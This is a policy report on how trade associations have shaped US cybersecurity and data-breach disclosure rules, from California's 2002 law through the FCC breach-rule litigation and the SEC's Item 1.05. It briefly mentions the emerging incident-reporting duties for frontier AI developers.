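# How industry coalitions have shaped cybersecurity disclosure rules, and what this predicts for AI incident reporting

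## What are incident disclosure rules, and how do industry coalitions influence them?

An incident disclosure rule is a legal duty to tell affected people, investors or a government body about a security or safety incident. In the United States, modern rules of this kind began in 2002, when California passed a law requiring organizations to notify residents whose personal data had leaked. Every other state eventually passed its own law. Federal agencies added rules for banks, hospitals, phone carriers, ports and publicly traded companies. Since 2025, three states have imposed a comparable duty on developers of the most advanced AI models. Trade associations have fought over nearly all of these rules, sometimes to stop them but more often to change their terms.

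One attack can trigger several disclosure duties at once. Suppose criminals break into a publicly traded bank, copy the records of two million customers and lock its payment system. State breach laws require the bank to write to the customers, who need to know what was stolen so they can freeze their credit and watch for fraud. If the attack is serious enough to matter to shareholders, Item 1.05, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requirement, obliges the bank to publish a notice so that investors can judge what the shares are worth. The bank must also tell its federal supervisor within 36 hours of finding that the incident is serious, so that the supervisor can assess whether the bank can keep operating.

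A further report may soon go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), under its unfinished rule implementing the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). CISA would use the report to offer technical help, limit the damage to other organizations and spot trends, according to a press release from Rep. Andrew Garbarino's office, *Garbarino, Tillis Introduce Joint Resolution For The Disapproval of Overreaching SEC Rule* (2023).

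These purposes call for different kinds of disclosure. CISA needs fast, technically detailed reports that don't have to be public, while investors need public disclosure but not most of the technical detail. In the same press release, the American Bankers Association objected that banks already tell their regulator about any hack and tell customers about stolen data, and that a public notice would only invite other criminals to attack the same bank. The association described the existing duties fairly, but neither requires banks to inform shareholders.

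### The parts of a rule

Lobbying on these rules is mostly about nine components, and a small change to one of them can matter more than the headline duty.

Covered entities are the organizations a rule applies to. Rules on much the same subject can differ a thousandfold in how many entities they cover. The Congressional Research Service, in *Cybersecurity* (2026), compared three rules from agencies inside the Department of Homeland Security. The Transportation Security Administration proposed to cover about 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators, while CISA proposed to cover about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors.

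The trigger is the event or finding that creates the duty to report, and the threshold is how serious the incident must be. The breach rule that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issued for phone carriers in 2024 has a broad trigger that includes accidental breaches as well as deliberate ones, a change that EPIC welcomed in *Sixth Circuit Upholds FCC Data Breach Notification Rules* (2025). The trigger excludes cases where an employee obtains customer data in good faith and nobody misuses the data or passes it on. According to Akin Gump's *Court Ruling Supports FCC's 2024 Data Breach Notification Regulations*, a breach meets the threshold if it affects at least 500 customers or is reasonably likely to cause harm. Carriers must still include every breach, however small, in an annual report to the FCC.

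For public companies, the threshold for disclosure is materiality, the securities-law test of whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. There is disagreement over which investor decisions count. SEC chair Paul Atkins has spoken of decisions to buy, sell or hold a security. The Council of Institutional Investors, in *SEC Solicitation of Public Comment on Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), prefers "investment or voting decisions", which is close to the SEC's own long-standing wording. The difference could matter when a breach hardly moves the share price but shows that directors ignored years of warnings. A pension fund might then change its vote on those directors but still hold the shares. SEC staff have also long resisted turning materiality into a percentage, so the test rests on judgment, and the company is the first to judge whether its own incident is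 material.

A reporting deadline depends on both the time allowed and the event that starts the clock. The Coast Guard's rule for ports and vessels requires reporting "without delay" and gives no number of hours. CIRCIA allows 72 hours from the moment an organization reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred, and 24 hours from a ransom payment. The SEC's Item 1.05 allows four business days from when the company decides that the incident is material. A company that does not yet know whether it is material can wait, as Consumer Reports observed in its *Letter in Opposition to the Petition for Rulemaking* (2025). The SEC expects companies to decide without unreasonable delay, but weeks may still pass between the discovery of an attack and the start of the four days.

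A report's content and confidentiality depend a good deal on who receives it. A notice under Item 1.05 is public from the start and describes the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact on the company. The form that CISA introduced in November 2026 instead has questions about malware, social engineering and insiders, and a standard vocabulary for attackers' techniques (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA for now, but companies that report voluntarily can have their reports shielded from public release.

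Liability protection limits what others can do with a report in court. Item 1.05 offers little protection because the notice counts as "filed" rather than "furnished". According to the legal site freewritings.law, this exposes the company to claims under the securities statutes if an early account turns out to be wrong. Finally, disclosure rules set penalties for failing to report. Under the CIRCIA proposal, CISA would first request information, then issue a subpoena, and could then refer the matter to the Attorney General or seek to bar the company from federal contracts. The Coast Guard can deny a ship entry to port.

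An interview with Todd Klessman, who led the CIRCIA rulemaking at CISA and joined a financial trade association in January 2026, shows how closely industry's wishes match this list. Klessman told Weldon (2026), in *Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, that the association wanted a higher threshold, less data to report and preserve, stronger liability protection, firmer promises of confidentiality and more harmonization.

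### The coalitions and their opponents

An industry coalition is a set of trade associations or companies that campaign jointly on a rule. The most persistent in this field is financial. Five associations signed SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), which asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05:

- The American Bankers Association speaks for small, regional and large banks.
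- The Bank Policy Institute represents universal banks, regional banks and the major foreign banks in the United States.
- SIFMA, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, represents broker-dealers, investment banks and asset managers. It is Klessman's employer.
- The Independent Community Bankers of America represents local banks.
- The Institute of International Bankers represents the American operations of institutions from more than 35 countries.

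The largest banks belong to several of these bodies at once, so five signatures do not mean five separate constituencies.

The US Chamber of Commerce lobbies for business across all industries. Three technology associations also appear often: BSA, which represents makers of business software; the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members range from chipmakers to internet companies; and TechNet, a network of technology executives active in both Washington and state capitals. Some of their members now build AI models, which is why the same associations are involved in the disputes over AI reporting.

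Sector groups defend a single industry. In the Sixth Circuit case *Ohio Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2025), the wireless association CTIA, the cable association NCTA and the broadband association USTelecom challenged the FCC's breach rule alongside two state business groups.

These organizations are willing to tell the government about attacks, but they resist compulsory reporting on short deadlines, especially when the report is public and can be used as evidence against the company. In November 2026, leading associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress to renew for ten years the law under which companies voluntarily share threat information (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). The Bank Policy Institute also says that banks strongly support such sharing.

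Fewer organizations are on the other side. Consumer Reports, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Secure Resilient Future Foundation jointly responded to the bankers' petition in July 2025. Large investors are a separate and wealthier interest group. The Council of Institutional Investors represents pension funds, endowments and similar bodies with about $5.2 trillion in assets. It accepts industry's point that company disclosure should concentrate on material facts, but it rejects the idea that less disclosure is a goal in itself, partly because investors can now search long filings with AI.

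### Where coalitions can change a rule

Coalitions can first influence a disclosure rule while Congress drafts the bill. Congress can set a term in the statute or leave it to an agency, and the agency cannot undo what the statute sets. CIRCIA set the 72-hour and 24-hour reporting deadlines but left CISA to work out which organizations and incidents to cover. After 2022, lobbyists therefore had much more room to influence the rule's coverage than its deadlines.

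The next stage is public comment. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, consider them, and then publish a final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. Mascellino reported that many commenters on CISA's April 2024 proposal asked for a narrower scope, less burden and a closer fit with other federal rules. CISA also held virtual town halls in March and April 2026, which gave companies another chance to be heard.

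White House review is less visible. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, examines significant rules before agencies issue them. Independent commissions such as the SEC were not subject to this review until an executive order of February 2025. OIRA's *How To Guide for E.O. 12866 Meetings* says any member of the public can request a meeting about a draft rule, and its *Modernizing EO Section 2e Guidance* (2023) adds that a meeting does not replace comments to the agency. Business Roundtable (2023), an association of chief executives, reported that participants in these meetings confirmed that the information they provided had often led to changes in rules. Participants have an incentive to believe their efforts worked, but their account explains why they keep attending.

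CISA's final CIRCIA rule reached this stage on October 1, 2026, with its text not yet public. Within days, the law firm Wiley advised companies and trade associations, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, to request meetings quickly and raise their concerns about scope, timelines, record-keeping and duplicate reports. Anyone can request a meeting, but organizations with a Washington law firm are more likely to notice the opportunity.

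A coalition that loses a dispute over a rule can petition the agency to repeal it. The financial associations did this in May 2025, eighteen months after Item 1.05 took effect. They returned in April 2026 with SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026), when the SEC asked for views on a wider overhaul of company disclosure. A petition puts the complaints on file for a commission whose leadership may have changed since the rule passed, as the SEC's had, though it does not oblige the agency to repeal anything.

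Congress can also strike down a recent rule directly. Under the Congressional Review Act, a resolution passed by simple majorities in both chambers and signed by the president voids the rule and bars the agency from issuing another that is "substantially the same". Rep. Andrew Garbarino introduced such a resolution, *H.J. Res. 100* (2023), against the SEC's rule, with public support from the Bank Policy Institute, the Chamber and the American Bankers Association. A House committee approved it 27 to 22 in May 2024, according to ProPublica's *H.J.RES.100*, but it went no further. Congress had struck down a rule in this field once before, in early 2017, when it rejected a broad privacy order that the FCC had adopted in 2016 and that included breach reporting.

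The telecom associations cited that vote when they sued over the FCC's narrower 2024 breach rule, arguing in part that the rule was too similar to the order Congress had rejected, as Foretek (2025) reported in *6th Circ. Upholds FCC's Telecom Data Breach Rules*. A divided panel ruled against them in August 2025. The majority reasoned that breach reporting was only one part of the 2016 order, so a rule about breaches alone was not substantially the same. The associations still gained something for future cases. Mayer Brown's *Sixth Circuit Allows Congressional Review Act Challenge* (2025) notes that the court claimed the power to review whether an agency has respected the ban on reissuing a rejected rule in substantially the same form.

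### Three meanings of harmonization

Harmonization means making overlapping reporting rules fit together, and hardly anyone opposes it. SIFMA's *SEC Cyber Disclosure Rule Endangers Victims and Fails to Advance Investor Protections* (2025) cites a government count of 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The Congressional Research Service cautions that it is unclear how many facilities the overlaps among the three Homeland Security rules would affect. The term "harmonization" also covers three quite different remedies.

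The mildest option is for each agency to keep its own rule but use common definitions or forms. In their April 2026 letter, the financial associations asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05 or, failing that, to narrow its definition of a cybersecurity incident to match the one bank regulators use. With matching definitions, a bank would still have to file two reports, but it could apply the same test to both.

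Reciprocity means that a report made under one rule satisfies another. Under CISA's proposal, a bank that had reported to its own regulator would not have to report separately to CISA if the first report was substantially similar in content and timing to the one CISA requires, and if the regulator had signed an agreement to share it. Whether the bank qualified would then depend on how similar the reports had to be.

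Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. For example, a national breach notification statute could replace the fifty state ones. Congress has considered such bills since the mid-2000s but has passed none. A strict statute would strengthen protection in states with weak laws, while a lax one would remove duties that no other rule imposes.

### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002 | California passes the first state breach notification law. |
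| 2007 | The FCC issues its first breach notification rule for phone carriers. |
| 2016–2017 | The FCC adopts a broad privacy order; Congress strikes it down. |
| 2018 | The last two states without a breach law pass one. |
| March 2022 | CIRCIA becomes law. |
| July 2023 | The SEC adopts Item 1.05, which takes effect in December. |
| April 2024 | CISA proposes its CIRCIA rule. |
| May 2024 | A House committee votes to disapprove the SEC rule; the resolution then stalls. |
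| May 2025 | Five financial associations petition the SEC to repeal Item 1.05. |
| August 2025 | The Sixth Circuit upholds the FCC's 2024 breach rule. |
| September 2025 | California enacts incident reporting for frontier AI developers; New York follows in December and Illinois in 2026. |
| October 2025 | CISA misses the statutory deadline for its final rule. |
| October 2026 | The final CIRCIA rule goes to the White House for review. |
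| November 2026 | CISA introduces a more detailed voluntary reporting form while the rule is still under review. |

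## How did industry shape breach notification laws?

### How California's law passed

California's breach notification law began as an afterthought to another bill. In February 2002 Joseph Simitian, a first-term member of the State Assembly, was drafting a modest bill requiring websites to post a privacy policy and follow it. Less than two days before the deadline for new bills, he asked two privacy lawyers whether they would add anything. One, Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley's law school, suggested a duty to tell people when someone had gained unauthorized access to their confidential data. The other, Chris Kelly, later Facebook's chief privacy officer, expected huge resistance but thought the clause might be useful to give away in bargaining. Simitian gave this account in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (2009).

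The bill left the Assembly with 41 votes, the bare minimum. On April 5, hackers had broken into a state payroll database holding the names and Social Security numbers of about 265,000 state employees. The state discovered the intrusion on May 7 and told its employees on May 21. All 120 members of the legislature were among the victims. Steve Peace, who chaired the Senate's privacy committee, now wanted a notification law too. He and Simitian agreed to put the clause into two identical bills, Peace's SB 1386 and Simitian's AB 700, and both passed that summer. Simitian mainly credits the breach for their passage, but he adds that the bills also gave Republicans a chance to criticize the state bureaucracy, because they covered government agencies.

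The Investment Company Institute (2002), the trade association for mutual funds, opposed SB 1386 in a letter to Peace that June. It said that one of its members had 15 million shareholders and would have to spend about $5 million on postage alone for each breach. It also argued that publicity would reward hackers and that notices would make customers worry about something they could do little to prevent. The Institute thought that any notice should go to the police instead. It added that a company which never looked for intrusions would never have to report one. This was a good objection, since the duty to notify begins only when a company discovers a breach. The claim that customers could do little was weaker, because the Institute itself noted that California was helping state employees block access to their credit files, though the Institute feared that this would give them a false sense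 of security.

The Institute's most specific complaint was about what would trigger notice. The draft required notice if personal information "was, or may have been, accessed by an unauthorized person", which would include an employee who opened the wrong file. The legislative tracker Open States lists five more rounds of amendments after the date of the letter. CSU Bakersfield's *California SB 1386* summarizes the enacted law, which requires notice if information "was, or is reasonably believed to have been, acquired by an unauthorized person". Unlike the draft, the law doesn't require notice when a breach is merely possible or when someone only viewed the data. The sequence doesn't prove that the letter caused the change, but the final wording was closer to what the Institute wanted.

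Legislators also limited the cost of notification. The California Franchise Tax Board's *Legislative Change No. 02-33* (2002) explains that a state agency facing more than $250,000 in notification costs could use "substitute notice", and businesses got the same option. Substitute notice means email, a posting on the organization's website and an announcement to statewide media. An organization facing the $5 million mailing that the Institute feared could have used substitute notice instead.

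The law the California Legislature passed exempted encrypted data. It covered a person's name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's license number, or a financial account number and its access code, and only if the name or the other item was unencrypted. A thief who copies a properly encrypted file can't read it, so a notice would warn customers of a danger they probably don't face. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2019) also described the exemption as an incentive to encrypt. This concession to business is the easiest in the field to defend, because a company can escape the duty only by removing most of the risk. The original wording mistakenly exempted encrypted data even if the thief had also taken the key, but California has required notice in that case since 2017.

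### ChoicePoint and the spread to fifty states

The California law took effect in July 2003, and for well over a year no other state had one in force. In February 2005, ChoicePoint, a data broker with about 19 billion records, disclosed that it had sold personal data on about 145,000 people to fraudsters posing as business owners. California law required ChoicePoint to notify only Californians, but after heavy publicity the company told people in other states too (Regan, *Federal Security Breach Notifications*, 2009). LexisNexis, Bank of America and Citibank soon disclosed breaches of their own. By the end of October, a consumer group had counted 80 breaches in eight months, involving more than 50 million people.

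Legislators in other states could see that their own residents might not have been notified without California's law. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) counts eight more state laws that took effect in 2005 and nineteen in 2006. By the end of 2009, 45 states had a breach notification law. Alabama and South Dakota were the last states to adopt one, in 2018.

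The rapid spread of state laws gave companies a reason to want a single national duty to notify, even if they would have preferred none. The customer's state of residence determines which law applies, so a retailer in Oregon that loses a Californian's data has to follow California's rules for that customer. In May 2005, three months after the ChoicePoint disclosure, the Business Software Alliance, as BSA was then called, proposed a federal notification law to head off "an onerous regulatory environment" of differing state rules. Banks and other financial companies soon made a uniform law one of their top priorities.

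### Notice of every theft, or only of harmful ones

Many states copied California's rule that a company must give notice once it reasonably believes an unauthorized person has acquired the data. Others added a risk-of-harm test. Florida's statute lets a company withhold notice if, after investigating and consulting law enforcement, it reasonably concludes that the breach has not led and probably will not lead to identity theft or other financial harm. The company must put that conclusion in writing and send it to the state.

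Suppose a thief takes an unencrypted laptop with customer records and the police recover it a week later. Under an acquisition trigger, the company can hardly avoid notifying customers, because a stranger had their records. Under a harm trigger, it can examine the laptop, find no sign that anyone opened the files, and decide not to notify them. But the company is then judging its own incident, and it has an obvious interest in finding that harm is unlikely.

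Industry obtained the harm test in a sizable minority of states. Romanosky and colleagues counted at least 25 states with acquisition triggers when 45 had laws, which leaves at most 20 with the harm test. The test helped national companies less than it seemed to, because a company whose breach affected customers in every state still had to notify those in California, and the ChoicePoint case had shown how hard it then was to keep quiet in the other states. A hospital or small bank whose customers all lived in one harm-test state gained more.

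The main argument for the harm test is that people ignore warnings if they get too many. When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked for views on a breach rule for medical records, commenters warned that patients would be "flooded" with notices about harmless incidents, or would panic and waste money on precautions (HHS, *Breach Notification for Unsecured Protected Health Information*, 2009). Privacy officers from hospital systems in Oregon and Boston made the same case at a conference the following year (Dissent, *HIPAA Harm Threshold Works, Say Providers*, 2010).

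People do ignore breach notices. Romanosky and colleagues cite a federal survey in which 44 percent of identity theft victims had disregarded breach letters. They also report that fewer than one in ten of the 163,000 consumers in the ChoicePoint breach took up free credit monitoring. But overload can't explain the ChoicePoint response, because those letters went out in 2005, when only California had a law in force and hardly anyone had received many notices. Optimism, inertia and unclear letters about which data had leaked are more likely causes, and sending fewer letters would fix none of them. The figures support industry's claim that notices often fail, but give little support to its explanation that people receive too many.

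### Why Congress never passed a national law

Members of Congress introduced almost twenty bills on breach notification in the two years after the ChoicePoint breach. Senate committees approved three and House committees approved another three, but an attempt to reconcile two of the House bills failed. Senate committees approved three more in the following Congress. Regan attributes the failure to pass a general law partly to overlapping committee jurisdictions and partly to disagreements over preemption, the purpose of notices and which organizations to cover. A general law would have had to settle disputes between industries, but Congress could legislate for a single sector without much trouble. It passed a law on veterans' records after a breach affecting 26.5 million people, and one on health records in 2009.

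The worst of these disputes was between banks and retailers. Banks had been subject to federal rules on customer data since 1999, while retailers had no comparable law. In 2007 the owner of T.J. Maxx and Marshalls disclosed that hackers had taken customers' card data. Banks had to replace cards and cover fraud, and a lawyer at the American Bankers Association complained that they were "left having to pay for the mistakes of retailers". The breach, of more than 47 million records, also cost the retailer a reported $178 million, according to Romanosky and colleagues. Banks wanted a national law that would impose security standards on retailers. Retailers wanted one that would not treat a shop like a bank, and that would make banks and payment companies announce their own breaches instead of leaving the merchant to do it.

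In 2015 the two camps had competing bills in separate House committees. Reps. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Peter Welch, a Democrat, introduced the Data Security and Breach Notification Act (H.R. 1770), which the Energy and Commerce Committee approved in April by 29 votes to 20. It would have replaced the state notification laws with one federal standard, under which companies could skip notice if there was no reasonable risk of identity theft, fraud or other economic harm. Companies would have had 30 days to report a breach, starting only after they had determined its scope and restored their systems. These provisions would have given companies most of what they had sought from the states.

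The Financial Services Committee had its own bill, the Data Security Act (H.R. 2205), which would have extended security standards similar to those for banks to retailers and other businesses. Banking associations supported the bill and retail associations opposed it. The committee approved it in December, 46 to 9. Neither bill reached a vote of the full House.

Both bills would also have displaced state law, which drew a separate set of opponents. In July 2015 the attorneys general of 47 states and territories urged Congress to leave state breach laws alone. Consumer groups objected that residents of states with strong laws would lose protection, particularly where a leak caused embarrassment or danger rather than financial loss. They could have accepted a federal minimum that states were free to exceed, but companies wanted fewer laws to comply with, and a minimum would have added another.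 (The same disagreement has since arisen over state AI laws.) Each of these groups could tolerate the existing state laws but might not have been able to tolerate a rival's federal bill. By 2015 only three states had no breach law, so consumers also had little to gain from a compromise.

### The harm test in health care

The 2009 law on health records defined a breach as an improper use or disclosure that "compromises the security or privacy" of the information. HHS had to decide what "compromises" meant. Many commenters asked for a harm test, arguing that the statute implied one and that many states already had one. HHS agreed, and its interim rule that August required notice only if an incident "poses a significant risk of financial, reputational, or other harm to the individual".

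HHS gave the example of a hospital that wrongly revealed that a named person had received treatment, without giving any details of the treatment. The hospital would have broken the privacy rules, but it might conclude that the disclosure posed no significant risk, and then it would not have to tell the patient. The risk would be greater if the information showed that the patient had been in a cancer ward or an addiction clinic.

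Industry got only part of what it asked for. Many commenters wanted passwords and other access controls to exempt an organization from giving notice, as encryption did. HHS refused, reasoning that an intruder who got past such controls could read the records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote a parallel rule for companies that store personal health records outside the medical system, and that rule had no harm test.

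The harm test lasted four years. Senior House members told HHS that Congress had considered such a threshold and rejected it. Bloomberg BNA reported that most public comments on the interim rule supported the test, but HHS dropped it in 2013. Healthcare Innovation's *HIPAA Final Rule Drops 'Risk of Harm' Standard* quotes the agency's explanation that some people had read the test as setting a much higher bar for notification than HHS had intended.

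Under the replacement, which applied from September 2013, HHS presumes that any improper disclosure is a breach unless the organization demonstrates a "low probability that the protected health information has been compromised". The law firm Poyner Spruill warned clients that decisions not to notify would be much harder to justify. A hospital can still avoid sending letters about a recovered laptop if a forensic examination shows that nobody opened the files. But it now needs evidence about what happened to the data, whereas a judgment about the likely harm to the patient might previously have been enough. Keeping an exception for harmless incidents, but making the organization prove that it applies, answers the worry about needless notices reasonably well and is probably a better design than either of the two state models.

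### The telecom associations' challenge

The dispute over phone carriers has lasted longer and is still unresolved. The FCC's older breach rule covered essentially only data about a customer's phone service. In December 2023 the agency adopted a broader rule, published in 2024, that also covers names combined with government identifiers, biometric data and similar details. The associations argued that the FCC had no authority over such data and that Congress's 2017 vote against the agency's earlier privacy order barred the new rule.

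The Sixth Circuit panel ruled for the FCC in August 2025 but accepted part of the associations' first argument. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the judges rejected the FCC's reading of the statute's customer-privacy section but upheld the rule under a general ban on "unjust or unreasonable" practices. On the second argument, the majority stressed that the 2016 order had a wider scope and that Congress could have rejected its breach provisions specifically but had not. It also found small but meaningful differences between the 2016 breach provisions and the new ones, including the new exception for employees acting in good faith.

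The dissenting judge used a chart from the associations' brief to show how much the provisions had in common: the definition of a breach, the data covered, the agencies to notify and the 30-day deadline. The judge objected that upholding the rule would let an agency revive a rejected package by reissuing it piece by piece. The judge also argued that striking down the rule would not leave customers unprotected, because carriers already had duties under state breach laws and other federal disclosure rules. The industry has long complained about overlapping duties, and this argument meant it could cite the overlap as a reason to remove one of them.

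On July 31, 2026, the full Sixth Circuit agreed to rehear *Ohio Telecom Ass'n et al. v. FCC et al* (2026) and vacated the panel's ruling. This also set aside two points that had favored the associations: the panel's narrow reading of the customer-privacy section, and its statement that courts may review compliance with the Congressional Review Act's ban on reissuing rejected rules.

Brendan Carr, who voted against the rule in 2023, now chairs the FCC, which had been considering since September 2025 whether to reverse it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Data Breach Rules Still Under Review, Agency Says* (2026). The agency's lawyers nevertheless defended the panel's decision in the FCC's *Response to Petitions for Rehearing En Banc* (2026), calling the case "a narrow question" about the agency's authority over consumer data.

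Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit to Rehear Case on FCC Data Breach Rules* (2026) reported that the associations kept litigating instead of waiting for the FCC to repeal the rule because they wanted the precedent gone too. The panel had read "practices" broadly, and the FCC had already cited the same power when it proposed rules on where carriers may put their call centers.

The associations' best evidence on the 2017 vote comes from Michael Fragoso, a former Senate lawyer who helped draft the resolution. He told the court that Congress had meant to reject the breach provisions, and that Senate rules did not allow a resolution aimed at only part of the order. If this is right, the panel faulted Congress for failing to do something it could not do. But under the associations' reading, a single vote against a large package would prevent an agency from reissuing any similar part of it, however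 uncontroversial, until Congress passed a new law. The full court, which has not yet ruled, heard argument on October 21, 2026, and asked both sides tough questions (Neenan, 2026, *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act*).

### Did the laws reduce identity theft?

Breach laws might reduce identity theft in two ways: people who receive a notice can protect themselves, and companies that fear having to send one can improve their security. Because states adopted these laws at different times, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could test the combined effect. They collected the identity theft complaints that consumers in all 50 states made to the FTC between 2002 and 2009 and grouped them into half-year periods. They then used a regression to test whether complaints in a state fell, relative to other states, once its law took effect. The regression controlled for fixed differences between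 states, nationwide trends, income, unemployment, population and other types of fraud.

They fell by an average of 5.7 percent in the manuscript version (95 percent confidence interval, 1.7 to 9.8 percent) and 6.1 percent in the published article. The researchers also checked whether states with more identity theft had adopted laws sooner, which could have distorted the comparison, and found no such pattern.

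The estimate is still fragile. Measured by complaints per 100,000 residents instead of the logarithm of total complaints, the fall was about 4 percent and only marginally significant. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* reported that an earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, had found no statistically significant effect. The complaints also include identity theft from every source, including stolen wallets and mail, which breach laws can't prevent. In one survey cited in the study, about 35 percent of identity fraud involved information under a business's control. If that share is right, a 5.7 percent fall in the total means that the laws prevented about a sixth of the theft they could have affected. This is a large effect, given how many people threw their notification letters away. Perhaps companies' security improved more than consumers'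 behavior did, but direct evidence was scarce. *Are "Better" Security Breach Notification Laws Possible?* (Winn, 2009) noted that New Zealand's privacy commissioner had spoken of emerging evidence of deterrence without citing any data.

An average effect also hides differences between the laws. Aniket Kesari objects that scholars have treated breach laws as if they did only one thing, when the laws vary in their harm thresholds, their enforcement and whether companies must also notify regulators. Kesari uses synthetic control, which compares each adopting state with a weighted mix of other states chosen to match its record before adoption. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes Kesari's later work.

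In one test, Romanosky and colleagues compared strict laws with lenient ones and found no significant difference in identity theft. Companies could cite this in favor of the harm test, since a law needed an acquisition trigger to count as strict. But it also had to cover every type of organization and let consumers sue, so the comparison did not isolate the trigger. And if the average effect of having any law was only just large enough to detect, the study could easily have missed a smaller difference between the two kinds of law.

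## What did companies win and lose in the SEC's disclosure rule?

### Guidance before the rule

Public companies had to disclose important facts to investors long before any SEC rule mentioned cybersecurity. In 2011, SEC staff issued guidance on how those general duties applied to cyberattacks. A company might have to mention an attack when it described its business risks, lawsuits or financial results. In 2018, the commissioners issued their own guidance, which covered the same duties and also advised companies to consider restricting trades by insiders between discovering an incident and disclosing it.

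Neither document required companies to announce an attack soon after it happened. When the SEC (2023) adopted Item 1.05, it said it no longer thought guidance was enough, because companies that reported material incidents mostly did so in their annual reports and varied in how much they revealed about cause, scope and impact. Staff had also found incidents that appeared in the press but not in the company's filings.

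Industry groups thought the existing system was working. ITI argued that disclosures should vary because each company has to judge its own case. When the Society for Corporate Governance surveyed its members, only 10 to 20 percent of the 192 respondents said shareholders had asked about various cybersecurity topics. The Internet Security Alliance cited a study that found fewer than 1 percent of breaches were material. SIFMA wanted the SEC to restate and enforce its guidance. But even if few breaches matter to investors, investors could still be hearing about those few too late. CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, said the guidance did not go far enough, and the Council of Institutional Investors said the lack of timely disclosure exposed investors to harm.

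### From the proposal to the final rule

The SEC proposed its rule in March 2022 and received more than 150 comment letters. It adopted a narrower version by a 3-2 vote on July 26, 2023, according to Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023). Companies report incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular reports.

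| Provision | Proposal, March 2022 | Final rule, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the report | Date of discovery; whether the incident is continuing; nature and scope; any theft, alteration or misuse of data; effect on operations; progress of repairs | Material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing; its material impact or reasonably likely impact on the company |
| Reporting clock | Four business days from the company's decision that the incident is material | No change |
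| Time allowed for that decision | "As soon as reasonably practicable" after discovery | "Without unreasonable delay" after discovery |
| Delay for national security | None | Up to 120 days, in stages, if the Attorney General finds a substantial risk |
| Related incidents | Disclosure of small incidents that become material in the aggregate | Disclosure of a series of related incidents that is material as a whole |
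| Later updates | In quarterly and annual reports, including repairs and changes of policy | In an amended Form 8-K within four business days, but only for required information missing from the first report |
| Board expertise | Disclosure of any directors' cybersecurity expertise | No requirement |

Companies won the most on what they had to report about an incident. The Bank Policy Institute, SIFMA and others warned that attackers could use a company's account of its repairs to choose targets. BSA and ITI said that such a detailed report would give attackers a road map. ITI also asked the SEC to require only material details, and the final wording, "material aspects", comes close to that. The SEC agreed that it should avoid giving attackers information they could act on. It dropped the specific requirements to report on repairs, stolen data and whether the incident was continuing. It also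 added an instruction that a company need not reveal technical details that would impede its response.

Investors may learn less as a result. Suppose attackers shut a retailer's warehouses for two weeks and copy some customer records. The proposal would have required the retailer to report both the shutdown and the theft, but the final rule lets it leave out the theft if it judges that only the shutdown matters to investors.

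The SEC kept its deadline of four business days after a company decides that an incident is material. The Bank Policy Institute, the Chamber of Commerce, Business Roundtable and both major stock exchanges wanted the clock to start only when the company had contained or fixed the incident. Other commenters asked for five business days, fifteen business days or a month, or wanted companies to wait for the next quarterly report. The SEC replied that a company would already have most of the information for the shortened report when it decided that the incident was material, and that companies have the same four days to report other unexpected events, such as the departure of a top executive. Starting the clock at containment would also have let companies stay silent longer if they were slower to make repairs.

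Companies did better on the time allowed for the decision itself. The Society for Corporate Governance and several others wanted the SEC to delete the words "as soon as reasonably practicable", which they thought would push companies into premature conclusions. The SEC changed the words to "without unreasonable delay" and gave examples of violations. For example, a company may not postpone a board committee's meeting to delay the decision, or rewrite its internal procedures to allow more time. If it knows that attackers have taken large quantities of especially important data, it may have to decide before it finishes investigating.

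The national security delay had the widest support. The SEC had not proposed one but had asked whether it should. It received more than fifty letters in favor of some kind of delay for law enforcement or security reasons, including letters from the Council of Institutional Investors and the association of state securities regulators, both of which supported Item 1.05. The final rule lets the Attorney General delay a report by up to 30 days if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and then by up to 30 more. The Attorney General can extend the delay a last time, by up to 60 days, only in extraordinary circumstances and for national security. Any further delay would require an exemption from the SEC.

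Industry had wanted delays to be much easier to get. Many companies asked for one whenever disclosure would hamper a police investigation, and the bank associations wanted bank regulators to be able to grant one. The SEC replied that any agency could take its concerns to the Attorney General, and that the system would be unworkable without a single point of contact. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth doubted that officials would act in time, since in its experience they seldom put requests for delay in writing, even under state breach laws.

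The SEC also made a small exception for phone carriers. Commenters had claimed that Item 1.05 conflicted with many federal rules, but the SEC found only one conflict, with the FCC's older breach rule. That rule required carriers to report a breach of customer data to the Secret Service and the FBI, then wait seven business days before disclosing it to anyone else. The SEC let carriers delay their Form 8-K for that period. It refused to adjust Item 1.05 to fit CIRCIA, because the two serve different purposes.

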